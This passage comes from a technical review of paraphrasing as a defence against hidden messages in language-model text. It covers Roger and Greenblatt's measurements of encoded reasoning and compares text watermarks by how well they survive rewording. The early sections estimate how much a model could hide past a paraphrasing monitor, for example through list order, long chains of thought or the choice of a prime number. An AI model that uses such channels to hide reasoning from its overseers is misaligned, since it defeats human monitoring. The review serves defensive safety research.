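The criticism is fairer for sequence-level signals. No scheme was designed to encode information in the meaning, order or selection of sentences throughout an answer. The closest was one of the fixed-choice schemes, whose decoder matched the opening sentence to a list by similarity of meaning. But those openings were pleasantries that the paraphraser could drop without losing anything.

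The published examples suggest that a better-designed code would have survived paraphrasing well. One answer lists ten benefits of exercise, and the paraphrase rewords every item but keeps all ten in the same order. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to encode 21.8 bits, which is more than ten times what Roger and Greenblatt usually found after paraphrasing. Some orders would look odd, so fewer would be usable in practice. Still, item order could have carried hidden bits through their paraphraser, and none of their schemes used it. Their figure of 3 bits per kilobyte therefore describes the schemes they tested and is not a limit on what any scheme could achieve.

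### Newer measurements

Few researchers have repeated the measurement in the same form. Researchers who study hiding messages in text usually report how much a sender can embed. According to the survey by Yan and colleagues, the standard measure of capacity is the number of bits embedded per token, which does not depend on whether any of those bits survive rewriting.

*STEGOGUARD-LM* measures how well messages of one to four bits survive paraphrasing when they are encoded in choices between synonyms. Rewriting the text with a small model of 2 billion parameters prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages. Blind guessing would have recovered more than one, but the decoder returned nothing when the words it needed were missing. One would expect this result for a local signal in ordinary vocabulary.

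The result also depends on rewriting every text. When a detector set to avoid false alarms decided which texts to rewrite, the same rewriter stopped only one of the 104 messages. With a more sensitive detector, it stopped 72 but also rewrote 35 of 104 innocent texts. Developers therefore learn little about a system that paraphrases only suspicious text by measuring capacity with the paraphraser always on.

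The most direct experiments with frontier models are in *Despite Instructions* (2026), which reports that rewriting cut message recovery between AI agents from 98.8% to 45%, and that the agents partly adapted when the rewriting continued.

Most of the other new figures come from watermarks that carry a message, such as a user's identity number, instead of a yes-or-no mark. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) hides 16 bits in 200 tokens. It first expands the message to 32 bits with an error-correcting code, then lets each token carry weak evidence about several of those bits. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) compares seven such watermarks, each with 32 bits in about 300 tokens. *MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026) tests schemes with 36 bits in 400 tokens.

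The table shows their results on Roger and Greenblatt's scale, assuming about four bytes per token. The last column uses the 2023 formula for results about whole messages and the bit-by-bit count for results about single bits.

| Study | Rewriting | What the decoder recovered | Bits per kilobyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger and Greenblatt | GPT-3.5 | Usually under 2 bits per answer | Under 3 |
| Park and colleagues | Light paraphrase | Whole message 49% of the time | 8.6 |
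| Park and colleagues | Translation into French and back | Whole message 37% of the time | 6.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Paraphrase | 51–62% of bits correct | Up to 0.9 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 49.8–50.9% of bits correct | Under 0.01 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of more than a thousand. BiMark, a watermark tested in both studies, helps to explain why. Park and colleagues paraphrased BiMark text with a light setting of DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that lets the user set how much the words and their order change. The decoder still got 82% of the bits right. When Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini paraphrase BiMark text, the decoder got 50.4% right, which is no better than guessing. Their test was harder because they hid twice as many bits, but the decoder still got 66% right when they deleted 10% of the words instead of paraphrasing. Most of the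 difference therefore seems to come from how thoroughly the paraphraser changed the text.

*Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the bits that survive a mild paraphrase to the tokens left unchanged. A rewriter trained specifically to remove watermarks reduced the share of correct bits to between 53% and 60% for every scheme in the study.

Summaries show the same effect. Park and colleagues summarised texts to 30% of their original length and still recovered the whole 16-bit message 61.5% of the time. In another test, they recovered the message from 50 unedited tokens 76% of the time. A summary of about 60 tokens could hardly come so close to that rate unless it copied much of the original wording. A summary has to reword the text to remove this kind of signal.

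The 2023 formula can also undercount the bits that survive, as BiMark shows. After the light paraphrase, the decoder recovered the whole 16-bit message only 10% of the time, which gives 1.1 bits under the formula. The bit-by-bit count, based on the 82% of bits that arrived correctly, gives 5.0. For Park and colleagues' own watermark, the two methods give similar results, 6.8 and 7.8 bits, because the error-correcting code turns partial evidence into complete messages. The choice of estimate also happened to make little difference for Roger and Greenblatt's schemes. If a sender used many weak signals without error correction, much more information could survive than a count of complete messages would suggest.

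Nothing similar is hidden in the GPT-5-mini results, where single bits were already close to chance. Even if the best figure, 50.9%, reflects a real signal rather than luck, a reader would need about 50,000 answers with the same hidden message to be confident of each bit. *StealthInk* (2025), which describes a watermark that carries 24 bits in 300 tokens, also calls surviving a paraphrase a major challenge for watermarks that carry messages.

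All these watermarks are accumulated signals. Spreading bits over hundreds of words protects them from a light paraphrase, but in the one test with a recent general-purpose model, paraphrasing removed practically all the bits. The figures in the table don't apply to information in the order or meaning of sentences.

### From short answers to long reasoning

Roger and Greenblatt concluded that encoded reasoning would be mostly useless at 3 bits per kilobyte. But the answers in their study were at most about a page long, and models now write much longer chains of thought. A chain of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, so at that rate it could hide about 120 bits.

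That is enough for 25 letters of the alphabet, or for 28 intermediate results like the one in the political experiment. A detailed plan would not fit, but a model could point to one of many plans it already knew, or keep track of a modest calculation. An agent that wrote a million tokens would have room for 12,000 bits, or about 250 words of plain text.

The newer results give a wide range around the 120 bits. A text of 10,000 tokens could hide about 340 bits at the rate that survived the light paraphrase, but less than one bit at the rate that survived paraphrasing by GPT-5-mini.

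Multiplying a short-answer average by 40 could give too high or too low an estimate. It overestimates the number of bits for schemes that use only one place in a text, such as the opening sentence, because a longer text still has only one opening sentence.

It may be too strict for accumulated signals. Park and colleagues measured recovery of a 64-bit message from texts of different lengths, though only in unedited text. The decoder recovered the whole message 25.6% of the time from 200 tokens and 89.3% of the time from 500. By the 2023 formula, the information carried rose from 15.6 to 56.7 bits, a 3.6-fold increase for 2.5 times as much text. Part of the increase arises because the formula doesn't count partly recovered messages, which are more common in short texts. But a real sender also benefits from length, since error-correcting codes work better over long messages. Nobody seems to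 have published the same comparison for paraphrased text, which the extrapolation requires.

The length of text between paraphrases matters as well as the total length. Even if developers paraphrase a chain of thought at several points, as Roger and Greenblatt propose, the model can still use anything it has hidden since the last paraphrase.

An average is also a poor guide to texts in which the writer has a few very free choices. Roger and Greenblatt divide the difficult cases into those where the paraphraser cannot produce a good alternative and those where it cannot interpret the text well enough to identify what it may change. They mention unusual examples, the order of steps in code, and a large prime number chosen for encryption. A weak paraphraser might identify the number as a possible hiding place but be unable to generate another. A free choice among primes of 1,024 binary digits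 could carry more than 1,000 bits, over eight times the estimate for the entire 10,000-token chain of thought.

Roger and Greenblatt suggest limiting the writer's choices in such cases. An evaluator could penalise a model for using an obscure example where a standard one would do, such as the first in the relevant Wikipedia article, or for using a prime number not taken from a common cryptographic library. Coding standards could reduce the number of arbitrary decisions in a program. Roger and Greenblatt did not test these ideas on code or scientific papers, and they expected both to be harder to paraphrase than their two sets of questions.

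Roger and Greenblatt's experiment also used a paraphraser only somewhat weaker than the writer. GPT-3.5 was capable enough to reword GPT-4's answers to school-level mathematics questions. They warn that if developers can trust only models far weaker than the one they want to monitor, paraphrasing may damage the text too much to be useful.

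## Watermarks carried by word choice, after paraphrasing

Most of the evidence on accumulated signals comes from watermarks. Anyone who wants to pass off a model's text as their own has a reason to reword it, and since 2023 researchers have measured how much of the watermark is left after paraphrasing. Some could still detect it easily, while others found almost no trace.

### The red-green watermark

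Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the design that most later studies test. Before the model writes each token, the software does four things:

1. It feeds the preceding token into a secret function, whose output sets a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to divide the vocabulary, usually 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list.
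3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red one by e^δ.
4. It lets the model choose a token using the adjusted probabilities.

With δ = 2, the bonus multiplies the odds of a green word by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, the chance of the green one rises from 50% to 88%. If a red word has a 99% chance, the bonus only lowers it to 93%. The watermark therefore mainly affects the text where more than one word is likely. A stricter version that banned red words would sometimes stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

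The detector needs the secret function but not the model. It works out the colour of every token in a text and compares the number of green tokens with the number expected by chance. As before, the score is the excess over chance divided by the normal scatter.

In one published example, a 36-token passage has 28 green tokens, when about 9 would be expected by chance. Its score is above 7, and the probability of so many green tokens in unmarked text is about 6 in 100 trillion.

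The signal accumulates over many tokens, because ordinary text is full of green tokens too. Counting how often the model uses a particular word reveals little, because the word's colour depends on the word before it. "Large" might be green after "a" and red after "very". In 200-token texts with half the vocabulary green, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found an average of about 160 green tokens instead of the 100 expected by chance, and 98.4% of the texts scored above 4.

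Scattered edits do limited damage to the watermark. Suppose the strict version has produced 1,000 green tokens in a row, and somebody who knows the secret function changes 200 of them as harmfully as possible. Each change can also stop the next token from being green, so 600 green tokens remain and the score is still 6.3. However, a full paraphrase can change far more than a fifth of the words.

### What a paraphrase leaves behind

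Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested full paraphrases in their reliability study later in 2023. They generated text with LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and rewrote it with GPT-3.5 and with DIPPER, the adjustable paraphrasing model. They reported the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.999 before paraphrasing. Afterwards it was above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600, even though GPT-3.5 cut the longer texts to about 300 tokens.

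They also paid 14 graduate students to remove the watermark by hand while keeping the meaning and length, and offered $100 prizes to the best three. The students weakened the watermark more than either machine did, but the detector could still recognise it after about 800 tokens on average, with a false positive rate (the share of unmarked texts it wrongly flags) of 1 in 100,000.

Traces of the watermark remain because paraphrasers reuse phrases and long words. A long word often consists of several tokens, and whenever two neighbouring tokens stay next to each other, the second keeps its colour. To remove every trace, a rewriter without the secret function would have to avoid reusing any such pair.

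A calculation shows how much such leftovers can matter. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and a paraphraser copies a fifth of the tokens in unbroken runs. Of the copied tokens, 60% are green, compared with the usual 25% of the rewritten ones. A 200-token text then has 14 more green tokens than expected, and a 600-token text has 42 more. If the scores have their normal scatter, the results are:

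| Length after rewriting | Average score | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 2.3 | 0.95 | 48% | 2% |
| 600 tokens | 4.0 | 0.997 | 95% | 38% |

Someone testing the same watermark against the same paraphraser could therefore report that detection nearly always succeeds or that it nearly always fails. An AUC of 0.95 is high, but a detector that must almost never accuse an innocent writer would miss 98% of the shorter texts.

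Copied fragments also tend to cluster. If the 120 copied tokens in the longer text were consecutive, a detector that scored only that stretch would get 8.9 instead of 4.0. But it would have to search many stretches to find the right one, so it would need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, built a detector that uses this unevenness. It scores overlapping windows of about 50 tokens and looks at runs of green tokens within them. It then paraphrases the suspect text further to test how stable the pattern is. On 1,500-token passages that another model had already paraphrased once, the ordinary count had an AUC of 0.742 and the new detector 0.961. After eight paraphrases, the figures were 0.668 and 0.912.

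A detector's failure does not prove that paraphrasing removed the signal, since a better detector may find it in the same text. But Mansouri and colleagues compared watermarked machine text with human writing, so some of their trained detector's advantage may come from other differences between the two.

### Tests in which detection failed

Krishna, Song and colleagues had introduced the paraphraser DIPPER a few months before the reliability study, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They trained it on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels. At its lightest setting, DIPPER hardly affected detection of the red-green watermark. At its strongest setting, it caused the detector to miss more than two-fifths of the marked texts. DetectGPT, which looks for statistical signs of machine writing rather than a watermark,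 did much worse, with its detection rate falling from 70.3% to 4.6%.

As an alternative, Krishna and colleagues proposed storing everything a model writes in a database, then searching it for a text similar in meaning to the one being checked. With 15 million stored texts, this found 80–97% of the paraphrases at a false positive rate of 1%. The search works because paraphrasers have to preserve the meaning.

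In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) paraphrased the same news-style texts up to five times. Two rounds brought the detection rate below 50% in every setting, and five brought it below 20%. Human raters gave 70% of DIPPER's paraphrases high marks for preserving content, and a model could still answer questions from the passages with 95.5% accuracy after five rounds, down from 97% before paraphrasing. Repeated paraphrasing made texts of 50 or 100 tokens indistinguishable from unmarked ones. Sadasivan and colleagues left open whether longer texts would remain detectable.

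Most of the more recent tests have found the watermark harder to detect after paraphrasing than the reliability study did. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused that study's paraphrasing instructions, watermark settings and GPT-3.5 on texts of similar length. The AUC stayed below 0.8 for both of the study's versions of the watermark. They also tested their own red-green watermark, which uses the two preceding tokens to set the colours. Before paraphrasing, they detected it in 99.4% of 200-token texts at a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. After paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, they detected it less than 10% of the time, even when they allowed a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

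Some later studies changed which words are green. Rastogi and Pruthi (2024), in *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, tested a watermark with one fixed green list for the whole text. The table compares detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. Every row uses a red-green watermark, but the models and the strength of the bias differ.

| Study | Tokens | Rewriting | Still detected |
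|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | 300 | DIPPER, lightest to strongest | 97% to 57% |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | 300 | DIPPER, once | 81% |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | 300 | LLaMA-2, once | 55% |
| Rastogi and Pruthi, fixed list | 200 | DIPPER, light or strong | 89% or 63% |
| Mansouri and colleagues, ordinary count | 1,500 | Once or eight times | 42% or 24% |
| Luan and colleagues, own version | About 500–1,000 | GPT-3.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna | Under 10% |

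Two other tests gave results in the middle of this range. *PASA* (2026) reports 30.5% for the original red-green watermark after DIPPER changed much of the vocabulary and the order. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports 34.9% and 57.0% for a related watermark in two models. In that test, the detector flagged at most 1.1% of unwatermarked texts put through the same paraphraser.

### Explaining the disagreement

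Text length accounts for only some of the spread. The longest texts in the table, at 1,500 tokens, have some of the lowest detection rates. More text compensates for a weaker bias only if the other conditions stay the same.

The choice of measure explains more of the difference. The reliability study's best-known results for machine paraphrasing are AUCs, which average over every possible threshold, while Krishna and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 1%. A detector with an AUC above 0.9 can still miss most marked texts at a strict threshold, as the calculation above shows. The detection rate also depends on how evenly paraphrasing affects the texts. Mansouri and colleagues found that, after one paraphrase, the ordinary count had an AUC of only 0.742 but still detected 42% of the texts at a 1% false positive rate. That would make sense if the paraphraser left the watermark strong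 in some texts and almost erased it in others.

The threshold may also be less strict than it looks. Luan and colleagues set detectors to a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and ran them on a million unmarked texts, so each should have produced about 10 false alarms. The detector for the version of the red-green watermark that uses one preceding token produced 10, but the detector for a version that uses four produced 136.

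Paraphrasers differ greatly in strength. In Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay's *Vaporizer* (2026), one paraphraser cut the average score of a fixed-list watermark from 8.43 to 4.22, and another cut the same watermark's score to 0.93. Later rounds of paraphrasing can also remove less than the first. The ordinary count used by Mansouri and colleagues dropped mostly in the first round. Its overall decline was much slower than if each round had independently removed half of the remaining bias, which would leave about 3% after five rounds. This may be because the same paraphraser keeps leaving the same names and phrases unchanged.

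How well a watermark survives paraphrasing depends partly on how many neighbouring tokens determine each token's colour. Suppose a paraphraser keeps each token with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. With a fixed list, 70% of the tokens are certain to keep their original colour. If the colour also depends on one preceding token, both tokens must survive, and the share falls to 49%. With four preceding tokens, it falls to 17%. Luan and colleagues observed the same pattern in their own watermark, which kept the most signal with one preceding token and almost none with four.

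A fixed list should therefore survive paraphrasing best, but Rastogi and Pruthi found that outsiders can infer it from samples of marked text. They also tested a watermark that sets the green list according to the meaning of the preceding text. Paraphrasing with DIPPER reduced its detection from 93.3% to 45.5% at a light setting and 24.0% at a strong one. The signal still depended on the wording, because the model expressed it by choosing green words.

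Recent results may also be weaker because the watermark had fewer word choices to work with. Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, point out that models trained to follow instructions often have low entropy, meaning that few continuations are likely. A model has far less choice of words when asked "Where is Mount Whitney?" than when asked for a dreamy haiku. In one test on the 20% of prompts with the lowest entropy, watermark scores alone classified texts correctly 75% of the time.

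Luan and colleagues asked an instruction-trained model to explain things in very simple language, while the reliability study had a general model continue text from the web. This difference may have contributed to the lower AUC, and GPT-3.5 may also have changed between the two studies, but Luan and colleagues could not identify the cause.

A detector can catch a weaker watermark about as reliably as a stronger one until someone paraphrases the text. Suppose texts with one watermark score 12 on average and texts with another score 8, so that a detector with a threshold of 4 catches nearly all of both. If a paraphraser removes 70% of the bias, the averages fall to 3.6 and 2.4. With its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the detector would then catch about 90% of the first group but only about 53% of the second.

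In some recent tests, the watermark was hard to detect even before paraphrasing. SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, picks tokens through a tournament among candidates, using secret scores. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that a detector caught 39% of unparaphrased texts at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400, with 1% false positives. On computer code, the detector did little better than chance.

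*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed the red-green watermark from every text in which the detector had found it, and SynthID from 58 out of 59. But before paraphrasing, the detector had found the red-green watermark in only 30% of marked texts, and a fixed-list version in 17%. Watermarks that barely pass the detection threshold don't need much rewriting to fall below it. Most of the paraphrased SynthID texts fell into the detector's "uncertain" category, so the test does not show that their signals had vanished completely.

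### From a watermark to a message

Detecting a watermark takes one yes-or-no answer, while reading a message takes one for every bit. Suppose a plain watermark still scores 4 after paraphrasing. If a sender divides the same text equally among 16 bits, the score for each bit is 4 divided by the square root of 16, or 1. The reader then gets each bit right about 84% of the time, but all 16 right only about 6%.

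The difference shows up even without paraphrasing. *StealthInk* reports results for an earlier scheme, MPAC. As the message grew from 24 to 48 bits, the AUC for detecting the watermark fell only from 0.996 to 0.991, while the share of correct bits fell from 94% to 86%. If the errors were independent, the 24-bit message would be entirely correct about a quarter of the time, and the 48-bit message less than once in 1,000 attempts.

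Paraphrasing widens the gap between detecting a watermark and reading its message, so a marked text can still be detected after the message has become unreadable. In the 36-bit test described earlier, Jiang and colleagues found that their watermark still separated marked from unmarked texts better than previous multi-bit schemes did, and often better than the versions that carried no message. But a reader who tried to recover individual bits would have done little better than guessing.

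Newer multi-bit schemes have made progress against milder rewriting. *HiMark* (2026) reports robustness to paraphrasing and more accurate message recovery. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) hides 24 bits in 200 tokens and outperforms the schemes it is compared with, but its accuracy also falls as DIPPER changes more of the vocabulary and order. *CORE-BREW* (2026) is designed to withstand moderate edits, and the paper states that sufficiently aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most word-level watermarks, including its own.

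Like the schemes Roger and Greenblatt wrote, these watermarks rely on secret keys and special software that a model acting alone might not have. A watermark's owner can also increase the bias in word choice, though this somewhat lowers the text's quality.

The owner can also pool a large amount of text to answer the one question. If a paraphraser copied a fifth of the tokens, as in the earlier example, a 20,000-token dissertation would have an average score of about 23. Even if the paraphraser copied only 2%, the score would be 2.3, the same as for the 200-token text. Longer text also helps in recovering a hidden message, but the evidence is divided among the message's bits. A total score of 23 could support about 130 bits with a score of 2 each, which would make each bit correct about 98% of the time. With only 2% copied, there would be enough evidence for just one bit at that score.

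In one respect, though, watermark tests underestimate the danger from hidden messages. A watermark's owner needs strong evidence because a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent writer, whereas the intended reader of a hidden message already expects one and can act on a guess. If paraphrasing leaves an average score of 1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% catches only about 9% of marked texts, too few for a watermark to be useful. But if a sender favoured green words for "yes" and red words for "no", the reader would get the right answer 84% of the time. That is only about 0.37 bits per text, but it means a low detection rate alone does not show that a paraphraser has removed all the hidden information.

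## Watermarks carried by sentence meaning, after paraphrasing

Since 2023, researchers have also built watermarks from the meanings of sentences, which a paraphraser has to keep, rather than from word choice. These watermarks can survive thorough rewording, but most fail when a rewriter joins, splits or reorders sentences.

### Sorting sentences by meaning

*SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic method. It uses a sentence encoder, a model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers (768 in this case). The numbers are the coordinates of a point, and sentences with similar meanings have points close together. "Rain forced the organisers to cancel the match" should be near "The game was called off because of the weather" and far from a sentence about tax law.

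Three random planes cut this space of meanings into eight regions. The model then writes one sentence at a time:

1. The software finds the region of the previous sentence and uses it to set a random number generator.
2. The generator picks two of the eight regions as permitted for the next sentence.
3. The model writes a candidate sentence, and the encoder finds its region.
4. If the candidate falls in a permitted region and is not too close to a plane, the software keeps it. Otherwise the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

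The detector splits a text into sentences, works out which regions were permitted for each one, and counts the sentences that fall in them. It calculates the score as for the red-green watermark. An unmarked sentence has a 25% chance of passing, so in an unmarked text of 12 sentences about 3 would pass by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A text in which all 12 pass scores 6.0, and one in which 8 pass scores 3.3. A red-green detector would have a few hundred tokens to count in a text of that length, so each sentence affects this score far more than each token affects the red-green score.

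### Why a reworded sentence usually stays in its region

Rewording a sentence moves its point slightly, but the region changes only if the point crosses a plane. To make crossings less likely, Hou and colleagues trained the encoder on machine paraphrases of 8,000 news paragraphs, so that it would place a sentence much closer to its paraphrase than to an unrelated sentence. They also left a margin on each side of every plane and rejected candidate sentences that fell inside it.

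Geometry explains why a narrow margin is enough. Encoders compare sentences by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two points in the same direction from the centre and about 0 for unrelated directions. If a paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the original and both points are at distance 1 from the centre, they are √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45, apart. In a space of 768 dimensions, a move of that length in a random direction typically takes the point only about 0.45/√768, or 0.016, towards or away from any given plane, which is less than SemStamp's margin of 0.02.

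The margin rules out many candidates because most sentences lie close to the planes, typically within about 1/√768, or 0.036. If sentences were spread evenly in all directions, about 80% of candidates would fall inside at least one of the three margins, and the model would have to write about 20 candidates for each one the software kept. *k-SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later reported measured figures of 80.7% and 20.9.

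However, an encoder only approximates meaning. A paraphrase that a reader would accept as faithful may shift the emphasis enough to move the sentence's embedding across a plane. The theoretical result that a signal in the meaning fully survives rewording therefore applies to these watermarks only as far as the encoder and the paraphraser treat the same things as meaning.

### Rewording one sentence at a time

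Random planes can cut through a group of similar sentences, so a slight rewording can move a sentence into another region. *k-SemStamp* replaces the planes with clusters. It sorts sample sentences from one type of text, such as news, into eight groups by meaning. Each group's centre defines a region, and a candidate has to be clearly closer to one centre than to any other. This reduced the share of candidates that failed the margin test to 42.0%, and the average number of candidates the model had to write to 13.3.

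Hou and colleagues tested both designs on 1,000 news texts of about 200 tokens. Pegasus and Parrot, two small paraphrasing models, and GPT-3.5 reworded each sentence separately. The table shows how many texts the detector still detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Rewriting | Red-green | SemStamp | k-SemStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 93.9% | 98.1% |
| Pegasus | 82.1% | 83.7% | 92.7% |
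| Parrot | 31.5% | 56.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 33.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5, least overlap | 5.9% | 31.3% | 50.2% |

The attack in the last row generated many paraphrases of each sentence and favoured the one that shared the fewest pairs of neighbouring words with the original. It removed two-thirds of the red-green detections that had survived ordinary rewording by GPT-3.5, but less than a tenth of those for the two meaning-based watermarks. Most of the signal remaining in the meaning-based watermarks evidently did not depend on the original phrases.

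Even so, GPT-3.5's paraphrases moved enough sentences to other regions that the detector missed nearly half of the k-SemStamp texts. One reason is that a sentence that changes region can fail its own test and make the next sentence fail too, as with tokens in the red-green watermark. If each sentence has an 80% chance of staying in its region, two neighbouring sentences both stay only 64% of the time. Another 9% of tests pass by luck, so a 12-sentence text that originally scored 6.0 would score about 3.8.

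*k-SemStamp* also depends on knowing the type of text in advance. The detector caught 86.3% of watermarked book summaries reworded by Parrot when the encoder was trained on book summaries, and 65.5% when it was trained on news.

### More evidence from each sentence

Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PMARK* that earlier designs were fragile because each sentence provided too little evidence. PMark measures every sentence along four secret directions. For each sentence, the model writes 64 candidates, and the software ranks them along the first direction and keeps the upper or lower half, depending on a secret bit. It repeats this for the other three directions until four candidates remain, then picks one at random. Averaged over all possible keys, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen.

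The secret bits depend on a sentence's position in the text instead of on the previous sentence. Checking them requires the middle of the ranking. The full version of the detector estimates it from new candidates that the model writes for every sentence. A version that uses less computation assumes the middle is at zero, which is roughly true in practice.

Suppose paraphrasing moves a sentence across any given dividing line 10% of the time. In SemStamp, a sentence stays in its region only if it crosses none of three dividing planes, which happens 73% of the time. Both sentences in a pair stay in their regions 53% of the time, and a 12-sentence text scores about 3.2. In PMark, the same text provides 48 separate tests. After paraphrasing, 90% of them still pass, and the text scores about 5.5.

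After GPT-3.5 reworded book summaries one sentence at a time, the full version of PMark detected 96.8% of them at a 1% false positive rate, and the version that needs less computation detected 94.4%. SemStamp detected 76.0% and k-SemStamp 43.5%. Mistral-7B generated these texts, and it is larger than the model used for the 2023 and 2024 results. Hou and colleagues had found that k-SemStamp did better than SemStamp, the reverse of this result, so differences within a study are more informative than differences between studies.

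For these tests, Huo and colleagues assumed the detector would divide the paraphrased text into the same sentences as the generator had. This mostly holds when a paraphraser works on one sentence at a time, but often fails when it is given a whole passage.

### One merge breaks two links

If each of five sentences, A to E, determines the permitted regions for the next, the detector checks four links: A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. Suppose a paraphraser then joins B and C into a single sentence, BC, without changing their meaning.

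The detector can check only three links: A to BC, BC to D, and D to E. The link from B to C has disappeared. If BC falls in a different region from both B and C, the links on either side of it pass only by chance. D is unchanged, but the detector then checks it against the wrong regions.

In a text of 13 sentences, which has 12 links, one such merge lowers the expected score from 6.0 to 4.7. Two merges in different places lower it to 3.3, and three lower it to 1.7, although the text keeps its full meaning. Splitting a sentence also breaks the links on both sides of it and adds a new link that passes only by chance. Swapping two neighbouring sentences in the middle of a text breaks three links without changing any words.

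*SimMark* (2025) links sentences differently, placing the watermark in how similar each sentence is to the one before. Merging two sentences disrupts this link too. PMark avoids links between sentences by using numbered positions, but merging causes it a worse problem. If a paraphraser joins the second and third sentences, every later sentence's number drops by one, and the detector compares each of them with the wrong secret bits.

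Changes like these are common in ordinary paraphrasing. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts, and most had a different number of sentences afterwards. In one example, a sentence from a baseball report about what several players had scored became two.

They also measured the effect of changing only the structure, by deleting 20% of the sentences at random and leaving the rest untouched. SemStamp's detection rate fell to around 50% at a 5% false positive rate. This did at least as much damage as using Pegasus or Parrot to reword every sentence while leaving the structure mostly alone, which gave detection rates between 54% and 74%.

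### Lining the sentences up again

To handle reordered sentences, AliMark's detector searches for their original positions. The key is a long string of secret bits, cut into blocks of eight. The first sentence should match the first block, the second sentence the second block, and so on. A sentence's eight bits depend on which side of each of eight secret dividing lines it falls.

The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence, and the software keeps the one that matches best. Eight bits can form 256 patterns. If all were equally likely, at least one of the 64 candidates would match exactly only 22% of the time, but at least one would match seven or more bits about 90% of the time.

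The detector then looks for the alignment between the text and the secret string with the lowest total penalty. Skipping a block adds 8 to the penalty, and pairing a sentence with a block adds 1 for every bit that differs. If two sentences have been merged, the detector can skip one block so that all the later sentences line up with their blocks again. Kuditipudi and colleagues had used the same kind of alignment for tokens.

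AliMark's detector also tries to reverse the paraphraser's changes. It scores the text it received and every version made by joining one pair of neighbouring sentences or cutting one sentence in half, then keeps the highest score. For a 12-sentence text, it scores 24 versions in total. Because each version has at most one join or cut, the detector cannot fully restore a text in which the paraphraser made several.

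The table shows the share of watermarked book summaries that Li and colleagues detected at a 1% false positive rate. Pegasus and Parrot reworded one sentence at a time, while DIPPER and GPT-3.5 rewrote the whole text. Each range covers two paraphrasers.

| Watermark | No rewriting | One sentence at a time | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 91.4% | 65.8–67.9% | 17.0–20.3% |
| k-SemStamp | 98.2% | 60.5–68.5% | 12.7–15.3% |
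| PMark | 97.0% | 82.6–92.0% | 26.6–29.2% |
| AliMark | 100.0% | 93.8–95.2% | 55.8–60.2% |

The whole-text paraphrasers are also stronger, so structure explains only part of the drop between the last two columns. For PMark, though, structure is probably the main cause. In PMark's own tests, more than 90% of texts were still detectable after GPT-3.5 reworded them one sentence at a time.

AliMark's advantage was smaller on text in the style of web pages. It detected 36–37% of those texts after whole-text rewriting, compared with 26–29% for PMark. When Pegasus reworded them one sentence at a time, PMark detected 78.6% and AliMark 69.6%.

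PMark had already tested a remedy in which the secret bits depend on the combined meaning of the previous three sentences, which changes little when two of them are merged or swapped. GPT-3.5 was told to avoid the original wording and was allowed to merge and reorder sentences. At a 1% false positive rate, the full version still caught 75–97% of texts, depending on the model and the type of text, and the version that needs less computation caught 42–77%. k-SemStamp caught less than 10%. Several of the exact percentages would fit samples of only a few dozen texts, so the high figures are less certain than they look.

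### Making order irrelevant

*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed the dependence on sentence order completely. SAMark measures each sentence along two secret directions, each with a dividing line. For each text, the software randomly chooses one side of each line, and every sentence must fall on both chosen sides. If sentences were spread evenly, about a quarter of candidates would qualify.

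The detector is given the two directions but not which sides the software chose. It treats the sides where the text mostly lies as the chosen ones, then tests how strongly and consistently the sentences lean that way. Sentence order does not affect this calculation. Merging two sentences should also do little harm, because if both are on the same side of a line, the merged sentence probably will be too.

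SAMark also favours candidates well away from the dividing lines, so that a small shift in meaning does not move them across one. In one test, this preference raised detection after thorough rewriting from 67.4% to 93.2%.

Huo and colleagues tested whole-passage rewriting using GPT-4.1-mini with two different instructions. One asked it to rewrite the text, and the other also told it to avoid the original words and phrases. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for text from Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters.

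| Watermark | Book summaries, plain | Book summaries, new words | Web text, plain | Web text, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 64.0% | 34.4% | 77.7% | 29.0% |
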